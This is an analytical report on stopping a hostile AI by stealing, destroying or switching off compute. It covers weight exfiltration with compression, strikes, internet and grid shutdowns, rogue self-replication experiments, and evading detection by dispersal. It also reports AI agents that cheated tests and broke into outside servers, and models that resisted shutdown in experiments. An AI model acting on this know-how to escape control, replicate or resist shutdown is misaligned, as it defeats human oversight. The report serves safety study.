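A limited release can quickly become public, as two older leaks show. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and they were on public file-sharing networks about a week later. In January 2024 Mistral, a French developer, said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading while only a small group has them, but would struggle to confirm that they had succeeded.

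No leading developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights by early December 2026. In the closest reported case, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, expanded its disclosure of a data breach to include datasets and model weights, according to Cedar News' *Fireworks AI breidt bekendmaking over datalek uit met datasets en modelgewichten* (2026). Since Fireworks mainly runs open-weight models and customers' adapted versions of them, this breach is weak evidence about how well the big developers protect their own weights.

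People sometimes call unauthorised use of a model a leak of the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that outsiders gained access to Mythos in April 2026. They used the model on someone else's servers, so Anthropic could shut them out. Someone with the weights could have kept using it.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen weights would have strong reasons to hide it, and the developer might not have noticed.

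### Whether compression makes theft easier

The size of the weights gives defenders some protection, because sending terabytes out of a data centre takes time and may attract attention. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how much of this protection compression could remove. Their model starts with an attacker who can already read the weights but must send them out slowly:

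days needed = size of the weights × share left after compression ÷ data sent per day

chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection) ^ days needed

They use a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, which takes up 3.6 TB, and assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. The data rates below are the highest they consider for a service that sends its users only text and for one that also sends images.

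| Data sent per day | Without compression | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 GB (text only) | 6,000 days, 0.2% chance of success | 188 days, 83% |
| 31 GB (text and images) | 118 days, 89% | 4 days, over 99% |

In the text-only case, compression makes a theft with almost no chance of success likely to succeed. The result also depends heavily on the detection rate. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each day, the 188-day theft would almost certainly fail, while the four-day theft would still succeed about 83% of the time.

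The 32-fold figure is optimistic for the thief. Brown and colleagues compressed a small 1.5-billion-parameter model, then retrained it briefly to repair the damage. At 1.15 bits per weight, about a 14-fold reduction, its score on the MMLU exam fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 0.58 bits, close to 32-fold, it fell to 48.4%. A seven-billion-parameter model fell further, from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, though they gave it only a twentieth as much retraining.

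They also suggest that larger models could shrink by a factor of 100 or more. They infer this from how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, but they did not test whether the compressed model still worked. Even if it did, it might score well on exams yet be less accurate on long tasks, as with quantization. The thief would also need enough hardware to retrain the model, which could mean hundreds of accelerators for a trillion parameters.

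Brown and colleagues also tested some defences. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. A hidden mark in the weights, which records where and when a particular copy was made, worked better. It takes a tenth of a second to add to one layer and survived further training, although they did not test it against a thief trying to remove it. Such a mark could help investigators work out where a stolen copy came from, but it wouldn't help them find the other copies.

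### Substitutes and distillation

If humans destroyed every copy of a hostile AI's weights, other models would still exist. A published model from another developer would probably be less capable, and there would be no particular reason to expect it to share the hostile AI's goals. A surviving copy of the original weights would preserve both the abilities and the goals, so a strike that destroyed every copy would achieve much more than one that missed a single copy.

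The substitutes could still be dangerous. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. AISI points out that people can remove the safeguards from published weights, so training a substitute to refuse harmful requests would offer little protection. But someone would have to want to misuse it, and that person might be a human criminal, a more familiar problem than an AI trying to seize a country.

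A hostile AI might also prepare a substitute in advance. With time and access to some accelerators, it could try to fine-tune a published model to share its goals. Whether this would work reliably is unknown. Developers can't yet give a model exactly the goals they want, and an AI might have the same difficulty with a model built by someone else.

Distillation copies abilities without copying weights. A developer asks a stronger model many questions, records its answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Gordon reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. The result is usually much worse than the original, according to Brown and colleagues, but it could become cheaper to make. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, describes a flaw in OpenAI's software that let researchers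 move a model's reasoning, its record of intermediate steps, to another model. Those steps are valuable training material because they show how the stronger model reached its answers.

Distillation can preserve a model's abilities after its weights are destroyed, but it requires the stronger model to be running, so it has to take place before a strike. If open models' progress comes partly from distillation, destroying the best closed models would also slow the open ones.

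Goals might pass from one model to another in this way, but this is less certain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This happened only when both models started from the same or very similar weights. A hostile AI's goals might therefore pass unnoticed to later models from the same developer, but they are less likely to reach a rival company's model by accident.

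Whether the threat of destroying its weights would deter a hostile AI depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wants to survive would lose everything if its last copy were destroyed, even if similar models existed. An AI that wants a particular outcome, such as control of a country's resources, might not mind being destroyed if a successor with the same goal were ready to carry on.

### Whether weights are worth much without large clusters

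Hardware limits how much a hostile AI can do, but how far that protects anyone depends on the size of the model. A common objection to worrying about copied weights is that they are of little use without large-scale hardware, because a thief who copies them has no data centre and a single copy of a model can do only so much.

A gaming PC can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters. A model of about a trillion parameters needs thirteen H100s at 8 bits per weight, so most private individuals can't run one. The many companies, universities and governments that own a few servers can, as can anyone able to rent some.

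The objection is strongest for models of 5 trillion parameters or more, which need at least 63 H100s per copy. Few organisations could run thousands of copies of a model that large, but a hostile AI might not need to own the hardware it uses. A thousand copies would take 63,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.16% of the world's stock. If a strike on the large data centres left 26 million H100-equivalents intact, hardware would limit the AI only if humans could deny it access to nearly all of them.

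## Estimating what strikes and shutdowns could reach

Bombing is one of several ways to take hardware away from a hostile AI. Owners can switch machines off, governments can cut electricity or the internet, and nuclear weapons could disable electronics across regions. In the formula for surviving capacity, most of these options reduce the share not destroyed, which also excludes chips that have lost power.

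### Switching off known sites

The least harmful option is for owners to switch off their own machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that companies can do this server by server, but a powerful AI runs on many systems at once, so there is "no single plug to pull". The five hyperscalers could still together stop most of the world's AI compute, if they remain in control of their machines.

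How fast this works depends mainly on how soon people notice the problem. After AI agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI changed its procedures so that monitoring software alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. But Axios also reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, the system missed half of them in all ten trials. A government would need further time to decide. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which a simulated US National Security Council had to work out what a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents meant before it could recommend a response.

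The harm to people depends on how selective the shutdown is. Payrolls and hospital records mostly run on ordinary processors, so a cloud company could stop its accelerators and leave those services running. Customers would lose AI tools from every developer at once, whereas in June 2026 only Anthropic's customers lost theirs, for over two weeks. If the AI had taken over the software that manages a site, staff could cut all power to the building, including from its backup generators, which would stop every other service there too. Either way, the chips would be usable again as soon as someone restored the power, and weights stored on drives would survive.

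### What happened when drones hit data centres

Recent military attacks on data centres show what physical strikes do. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain (Associated Press, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'*, Fortune, 2026). Six months later, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, told customers that it couldn't restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three "availability zones" in the UAE. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the Bahrain region as effectively offline.

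Cloud companies keep availability zones separate so that one can fail without the others. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand. Customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). The hardware was lost for at least half a year, but the software could run elsewhere if its owners had kept a copy outside the damaged zones.

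On 6 October, Russia's defence ministry said its forces had struck four Ukrainian data centres, according to Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026). Russian attacks disrupted internet access and television in Ukraine, but Fortune reports that Ukraine had limited the damage by storing critical data in allied countries.

Ukraine then hit five Russian data centres between 8 and 18 October. Three belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, which has six. Yandex had rehearsed losing one data centre but lost three in four days. The other two served Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, and the social network VKontakte. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports persistent failures in payments, navigation and cloud services. Some courts reportedly had to postpone hearings.

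| Date in 2026 | State of Yandex's services |
|---|---|
| 11 October | Third site hit; search, maps, taxis and mail already returning, payments still down |
| 29 October | Key functions of every service restored |
| 10 November | 97.16% of cloud customers' data restored, the rest lost |
| 2 December | Access to 99.99% of files restored on Yandex Disk, its file-storage service |

The first row comes from Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026) and the second from Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). The November figure is from Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), and the December figure is from Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). All four articles rely on Yandex's own statements.

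Yandex restored the main functions of its services in less than three weeks, while experts expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. A hostile AI would presumably keep backups too, and it would have much less to back up than a cloud company.

These attacks also show that a strike can hit a site without destroying it. The Ukrainian manufacturer of the drones said its weapons had disabled several modules of Yandex's largest data centre, which suggests that others kept working (Xinhua, *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities*, 2026). That site, at 63 MW, has about a twentieth of the power of Colossus 2.

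The fate of Yandex's three AI supercomputers is less clear. Computing specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought that fire and smoke had probably damaged all three seriously, and that replacing their Nvidia chips could take years. Eleven days later, Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reported Yandex's statement that all three had escaped damage and that it was installing them at new sites. Yandex had a commercial reason to play down its losses, so the actual damage may lie between these two assessments. But even by Yandex's own account, the machines were still offline more than two weeks after the first strike. An estimate of the share destroyed should therefore count ruined chips separately from those only taken offline.

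A campaign designed to destroy accelerators might do more damage than Ukraine's did, but it would have far more targets. Ukraine struck five sites in eleven days. At that pace, it would take three to four and a half years to hit the 500 to 750 medium-sized data centres that may hold most of the world's AI hardware. Meanwhile, buyers receive around 80,000 H100-equivalents a day, more than the average data centre of that size holds. A larger air force could move much faster, but some of the targets would be in China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

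In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) leaves out strikes on data centres and power plants for a similar reason: they would be hard to scale up to the whole world. Vermeer considers an AI that has already spread across the globe, threatens an imminent catastrophe and can survive without human maintainers. Vermeer looks for technical options with worldwide reach that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice, and assesses three: shutting down the internet, electromagnetic pulse, and AI tools that fight the rogue system.

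### Shutting down a regional grid

Cutting power to a whole region reaches hardware that nobody has located, including smuggled servers and gaming PCs. Vermeer briefly mentions this option as one authorities might prefer to an electromagnetic pulse when they know roughly where the AI is running.

A blackout affects people before it affects the AI. Homes lose power at once, but large data centres have generators, usually with fuel for a day or more, and some of the biggest AI sites have their own gas-fired power plants. Spain and Portugal restored most of their supply within a day of their blackout in April 2025, and a blackout that short might not stop a well-supplied data centre.

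A long blackout can kill many people. In February 2021, a winter storm left more than 4.5 million Texas homes without electricity, some of them for days. The state's health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them involving hypothermia. Texas has more large AI sites than any other state. To stop those sites through the grid, a government would have to cut the region's power until their backup generators ran out of fuel, and this still would not stop sites that generate their own power. The chips would survive and could run again when the electricity returned.

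### Disconnecting the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and its existing copies from working together. Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet.

One option is to disrupt routing, the system by which networks tell each other where to send data. To do this, the US government would need to control nearly all the largest network operators at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.

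Another option is to disable the domain name system, which turns website names into the numeric addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more practical option. Other servers keep temporary copies of the records, so the shutdown would not take effect immediately, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. However, a capable AI would depend on names far less than people do, because software can use the numeric addresses directly.

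The third is to break the physical connections. The world has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and over 600 undersea cables laid or planned. Vermeer thinks that humans could disrupt most traffic by disabling a small fraction of these, but could not disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful. Satellites and private links would still carry data.

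These measures destroy no chips, so in the formula they leave the share not destroyed at 100% and reduce the other two shares. They would stop a model split between homes and a training run spread over many sites. But a copy on one cluster of thirteen H100s could keep running, and a room of 792 accelerators like Marin's could keep training. Anyone with a fast connection can copy a model the size of GLM-5.2 in a few hours, so a measure that takes a day to work might come too late.

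Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. Humans would then have to find and delete its copies without using the internet. They would also lose payments, many public safety systems, and some of the controls for power and water. The Yandex outage, which stopped taxis and bank transfers in one country, was a much smaller disruption of this kind. Vermeer expects massive economic harm unless societies have prepared.

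### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground and can destroy the electronics connected to them. Vermeer treats this as a last resort and estimates that one detonation would expose about 100,000 square kilometres to a strong pulse. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 detonations:

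150,000,000 km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² per detonation = 150

Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. They would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be.

According to Vermeer, the attack would make sense only if four conditions held: the pulse disabled enough equipment, the attacker had enough suitable weapons, the pulse hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity's ability to fight back, and other nuclear powers did not retaliate. Vermeer doubts that all four could hold.

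Nobody can test the first condition without setting off a real pulse, but there are reasons to doubt it. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so power lines are more exposed than the servers inside. The attack could therefore cripple the grid but leave many accelerators intact, and an AI with its own power supply or good backups might recover before people did.

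Other governments could not easily tell the attack from the start of a nuclear war, and the United States might cause the catastrophe it wanted to prevent. About 72% of AI compute is in the United States, so the country would also have to set off dozens of weapons above its own cities to reach hardware that American owners might be able to switch off.

### Sending AI tools against the rogue system

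Vermeer's remaining option is software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing time to leave less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue system's copies and delete them. In principle, such tools could reach any connected device, including phones and television boxes that would be impractical to bomb, without damaging the hardware.

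Nobody has built such a tool for this purpose, so its speed and reliability are unknown. It would have to break into machines and withstand a capable opponent. Vermeer worries that the tool might need as much independence as the AI it was hunting, in which case humans could lose control of it too. Restrictions that kept it safe might also make it too weak to defeat that AI.

The hunter would have a big advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to run on whatever machines it could take. The hunter would lose that advantage if humans had already switched off or bombed the data centres, and it could not travel through a disconnected internet. Vermeer therefore suggests using AI tools first, then measures against the internet, and electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. Even a successful hunter would miss weights stored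 on an unplugged drive.

Vermeer considers AI tools highly speculative but more likely to work than the other two options, and concludes that no existing technical option is likely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide. Vermeer puts more weight on preventing the situation and on agreeing with other countries beforehand how to respond, and leaves open how well humans could do against an AI that is still mostly in known data centres.

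### How much would keep running

The table applies some of these options to the stock of 40 million H100-equivalents. The third row assumes that four-fifths of the hyperscalers' chips are in the United States. The figures for strikes use the middle estimate of 14 million H100-equivalents at the 99 large sites.

| Action | H100-equivalents stopped | Still running | Share not destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
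| The five hyperscalers switch off everything they own | 28 million | 12 million | 29% |
| Every owner in the United States switches off | 29 million | 11 million | 28% |
| Both of these | 34.5 million | 5.5 million | 14% |
| Strikes ruin half the chips at the 99 large sites | 7 million | 33 million | 83% |
| Strikes ruin all the chips there | 14 million | 26 million | 65% |
| The internet goes down | None | 40 million, poorly connected | 100% |

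Cooperation achieves far more than bombing, but the measures in the first three rows of the table fail if the AI has already taken control of the machines. Strikes would still work in that case, and their effects would last longer. The table excludes regional blackouts and electromagnetic pulse because there is no good basis for estimating their effects. Those of a blackout depend on how much fuel each site has, and those of a pulse depend on shielding that nobody has tested under real conditions.

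### Why the remaining targets cost more

Each strike on a large site removes a lot of computing power and mostly damages AI services. Once those sites are gone, each further strike removes less computing power and harms more people. The next table shows roughly how many targets an attacker would have to destroy completely to remove one million H100-equivalents.

| Target | H100-equivalents at each | Number needed | What people would lose |
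|---|---|---|---|
| One of the five largest sites | 980,000 | 1 | Mostly AI services |
| Another large site on the list | 96,000 | 10 | AI services and some ordinary cloud services |
| A medium-sized data centre | 45,000 | 22 | Payments, stored files and business software |
| A server with eight B200 accelerators | 20 | 50,000 | Part of a firm, university or hospital |
| A gaming PC with an RTX 4090 | 0.33 | 3 million | Homes |

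Dispersal therefore makes denial more destructive as well as less effective. A government might accept losing a few AI campuses to stop a dangerous system, but no sane government would bomb 50,000 workplaces for the same amount of computing power, let alone three million homes. The laws of war also forbid attacks on civilians and give hospitals special protection. An AI could foresee this, so the threat would deter it no better than in Thompson's zinc example.

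For small targets, humans would have to rely on the owners to shut them down. A hospital can unplug its own server with little disruption, and 50,000 organisations could in principle do so on the same afternoon. But each would have to be willing, and those that didn't want to switch off everything would need a way to tell whether the AI was on their machines.

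## Estimating whether surviving copies could spread and rebuild

Surviving capacity describes a single moment, just after a strike. If the AI then gains hardware faster than humans take it away, the strike has only bought time:

time gained = doubling time × number of doublings needed to recover

Growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings. If an AI's hardware doubles every five days, it needs about 17 days to get from 1,000 H100-equivalents back to 10,000, so a strike that destroys 90% of its hardware sets it back 17 days. Destroying 99% sets it back 33 days, and destroying 99.9% sets it back 50. Slowing the growth so that each doubling takes ten days adds as much delay as destroying 99% of the hardware instead of 90%, and it does far less harm once the remaining targets are workplaces and homes.

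The five-day figure is only an assumption. In tests, AI systems have copied themselves in under an hour, while real networks of machines have taken weeks or months to double in size after a crackdown.

### METR's threat model

An influential early account of such growth is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of the evaluation organisation METR published in November 2024. In this scenario, a model's weights first leave the developer's control through theft, publication or the AI's own actions. The copies then earn or steal money to rent or buy accelerators, or take over other people's machines. More hardware lets them do more work, which brings in more hardware. Clymer and colleagues used 10,000 H100-equivalents as the threshold for a large rogue population and found no obstacle that would clearly stop an AI from reaching it.

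They disagreed about how serious the threat was, and METR gave it lower priority than some other dangers. A population of rogue AIs would have far less compute than the leading developers, and it would need other abilities to do catastrophic damage. An AI with those abilities might be more dangerous inside a company that had already given it access to a large cluster.

The 10,000 mark is easier to reach now because it is a smaller share of the world's stock, one part in 4,000 compared with about one in 670 at the end of 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s. At that price, running the whole population would cost between $220 million and $350 million a year. Most criminal groups couldn't pay that much, but Americans reported losing over $16 billion to online crime in 2024, according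 to the FBI.

What the AI could do with 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on the model's size. That much hardware could hold about 160 copies of a model with 5 trillion parameters, or at least 10,000 copies of one with 27 billion.

### What the replication experiments found

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, provides an earlier baseline. It divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new hardware and staying there. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This is a low threshold, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would meet it. RepliBench also scored the parts separately, so it did not test whether a model could carry out the whole process.

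In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an AI agent could break into a server, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto it, and get the copy to answer questions. Agents running on closed models could not copy their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model with 122 billion parameters.

| Agent | Model it copied | Runs without a refusal | Share that produced a working copy |
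|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 33% |

The success rates leave out runs in which the agent refused the task, as GPT-5.4 did more than half the time.

In another test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B, running on one machine, a single instruction. It copied itself to a second machine, that copy spread to a third, and the third copy spread to a fourth. The machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and the three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. One completed chain shows that this is possible but is not enough to estimate a success rate. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at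 the third, although each step used a different target.

Each target was deliberately weak, with one planted flaw and no defensive software. The researchers told the agent which server to attack but left it to find the flaw. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. If an agent needed four days to find such a server and an hour to copy itself, halving the copying time would hardly speed up its spread.

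Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, studied how a worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine, spreads through a whole network. Their worm used an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. They released it in an isolated test network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. In 15 seven-day trials, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network.

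The number of infected machines is a poor measure of the computing power the worm controls. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs, and on the others the worm had to send its model queries elsewhere. If it infected GPU machines at the same rate as the rest, it would control about three accelerators. During the main trials, the worm's reasoning ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the network, which may have sped up its spread. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on an infected GPU machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

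The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, then more slowly as the easy targets ran out. Linear growth is much less dangerous than repeated doubling. An AI that gains three machines a day takes one day to grow from three machines to six, but 100 days to grow from 300 to 600. The network was also unusually easy to attack, because every machine had at least one known weakness and none ran defensive software. On the other hand, the model was far from the best available, and most of its failed break-ins failed because it wrote faulty code, which better models do less often.

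Results on cheap hardware are weaker, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on Their Own* (2026) describes current systems for household devices as unreliable.

### AI agents that reached outside systems

Two incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents can reach computers outside their developer's control without anyone telling them to. In July, agents trying to cheat on a test ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models nine days after they first ran code there. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems.

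These agents were looking for test answers, so the incidents are better evidence about access than about replication. At the end of October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) still treated self-replication as a future threat. As of early December, there appears to be no public case of an AI escaping and keeping itself running for long.

### What would slow the growth

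The 17-day estimate assumes that every new copy finds more hardware as easily as the first ones did. Growth slows when the AI has already taken most of the machines it can reach, and when owners find and remove it. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a business to detect an intruder. If owners remove the AI as soon as they detect it, the AI loses half of its machines within 10 days.

In the table, the AI starts with 1,000 H100-equivalents and a doubling time of five days before any losses. The "pool" is all the hardware the AI could reach, including what it already has.

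| Conditions | Time to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Unlimited pool, no removal | 17 days |
| Pool of 20,000, no removal | 21 days |
| Unlimited pool, half of machines lost within 10 days | 33 days |
| Unlimited pool, half lost within 7 days | 58 days |
| Unlimited pool, half lost within 5 days | Never: losses cancel growth |
| Pool of 20,000, half lost within 10 days | Never: levels off just below 10,000 |
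| The same, but owners also fix the weakness | Never: peaks near 3,600, then shrinks |

A small pool and slow removal each cause only a modest delay, but together they keep the AI below 10,000. The last two rows show the value of patching the flaw that let the AI in. If owners patch the machine when they delete the AI, each removal shrinks the pool, whereas after deletion alone the AI can come back to the same machine.

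A patch can permanently stop a conventional worm, which carries a fixed set of attacks, but patching works less well against an AI that can find other ways in. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public only after their model's training data ended. When given the published information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An AI worm could keep adding machines to its pool as long as people discovered new flaws faster than owners fixed them.

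The pool may also be larger than 20,000 H100-equivalents. About 26 million would remain after a strike on all 99 large sites, and the AI would have a pool of 20,000 if it could reach only one in 1,300 of them. New chip deliveries would add to the pool. Buyers worldwide currently receive 10,000 H100-equivalents about every three hours, so humans would have to control new shipments as well as existing machines.

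An AI that pays for its hardware would also grow more slowly after a strike, because the remaining chips would become more expensive. Suppose each H100 earns the AI $21 an hour and costs $3 an hour to rent, with a deposit of one month's rent, or $2,160. The AI saves $18 an hour on each chip, enough to double its number of chips every five days. If the strike triples rents, it saves only $12 an hour per chip and the deposit rises to $6,480. Doubling then takes 22.5 days, and growing tenfold takes about 75 days. If rents reached $21 an hour, the AI would have nothing left to save and could not grow.

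Buying chips would be slower still. At $30,000 for an H100, each chip would have to earn $250 an hour to pay for another within five days. High prices do not directly slow an AI that steals computing time, but they give owners more reason to check who is using their machines.

### How Bitcoin mining and botnets recovered

Bitcoin mining is a real example of a large computing network losing much of its hardware at once. Miners run specialised chips that compete to add transactions to a shared record, and anyone can estimate the chips' combined speed. In May and June 2021 the government cracked down on mining in China, which then had nearly half of the world's mining power. The network's speed fell by about half by early July and returned to its previous level by December.

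That is one doubling in about five months. At that pace, growing tenfold would take around 17 months, far longer than 17 days. The crackdown also left most of the chips intact, so miners could ship them to countries where mining was legal, such as the United States and Kazakhstan. Few governments would knowingly let a hostile AI move chips into their countries, and bombing would leave it with fewer chips to move.

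However, the ban did not keep mining out of China. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of global mining fell to zero in July and August 2021 but rose above a fifth again in September. The location data are imprecise, so the true share may never have reached zero. Either way, a government with extensive control over its electricity grid seems to have left a large amount of banned hardware running.

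Botnets, networks of infected computers under a criminal's control, are a closer match for an AI that spreads by breaking into machines. In October 2020, Microsoft announced that it and its partners had disabled 94% of the TrickBot botnet's control servers, but TrickBot kept operating. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, one of the largest botnets at the time, and that April they removed its software from infected computers. In November, Emotet's operators restarted it using machines infected with TrickBot, which had survived the 2020 takedown.

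Emotet regained only part of its former size at first. The US Justice Department had counted more than 1.6 million infected computers before the takedown, and the security company Lumen counted about 130,000 in the four months after its return. The two counts used different methods, and nobody has published a reliable figure for how many machines Emotet restarted with. If it restarted with 1,000, it doubled about every 17 days and grew tenfold about every 57.

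A hostile AI would have fewer machines to target than Emotet's operators did, because it needs accelerators or a lot of memory, while Emotet could use almost any Windows computer. But Emotet returned because people who knew how to run it were still free, whereas an AI is both the software and its operator, so any working copy could start rebuilding.

Both cases suggest that a network can recover after losing most of its machines, but slowly enough for defenders to act if they keep looking. Neither supports a five-day doubling time that lasts for months.

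### Whether legitimate users could contain it

Sceptics of rogue replication point out that the population of rogue copies would be small. In December 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 170 times as much compute as METR's benchmark of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Legitimate developers could train better models than a rogue AI could and use them to find flaws first. The rogue AI would fall further behind the longer it hid.

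This is a good argument against the idea that a rogue AI would soon rival the leading companies. It is weaker after a strike, because the strike would also take away much of the defenders' computing power. If the hyperscalers and all American owners switched off their machines, the 5.5 million H100-equivalents left would still be 550 times the rogue population. But the owners of those remaining machines would have to be sure that the AI was not already on them, and would have to switch them from their normal work to defence. Defenders also have to protect every vulnerable machine, while the AI only has to get into some of them.

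Sceptics also argue that a rogue AI could keep up with the leading developers only if they slowed down a great deal, and that a world organised enough to make them slow down could also cut off the rogue AI's hardware. Cutting off the hardware is harder than slowing the developers, though, because it requires the cooperation of every business that rents out or resells accelerators, including those in countries that see an advantage in looser rules.

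Growth also makes an AI easier to notice. 10,000 H100-equivalents in one building would use as much electricity as 7,000 average American homes. More copies mean more payments, more network traffic and more chances for one to make a mistake that leads investigators to the others. Air and colleagues note that copying a model involves large file transfers and unusual GPU use, both of which defenders can look for.

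The need to avoid detection limits the size of each site more than the total computing power across sites. A group of 63 H100s, enough to run one copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model, uses as much electricity as about 44 homes, which is normal for a small business. Large file transfers are also routine at companies that work with AI. Investigators could probably find many such groups, but if the AI did double every five days, they would have to find most of them within a few days to stop it. AI tools like the ones Vermeer describes might speed up the search.

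### Whether an AI would resist shutdown

All of this assumes that the AI would try to survive. Some argue that it is difficult to design a capable AI that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) concludes that the leading arguments for this claim need substantial further assumptions.

One argument starts from the premise that an AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. Thorstad replies that an AI may have several goals at once. If it cares about human welfare as well as its task, it has a strong reason to stop when continuing would cause a catastrophe. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the AI cares little about people or that its other goals outweigh its concern for them.

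The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a more formal argument. He proves that agents meeting certain conditions will try to prevent shutdown whenever they prefer the outcome they expect from running to the one they expect from shutting down. One condition is that the agent cares about interfering with its off switch only because of the effects. Thorstad points out that a request to shut down changes the situation, because it is evidence that something has gone wrong. An agent could prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it on command.

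Thorstad also questions the experimental evidence. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Stronger wording cut Grok 4's rate to 2%, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. The task was also harmless, so the results are weak evidence about what a model would do in a catastrophe.

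These criticisms are a reason to think a hostile AI is less likely than some writers suppose. They have less bearing on whether destroying its hardware would stop it. Thorstad's argument is about whether an agent would agree to shut down, and destroying hardware would be necessary only if it refused. Dispersal makes it harder to shut down an agent that has refused.

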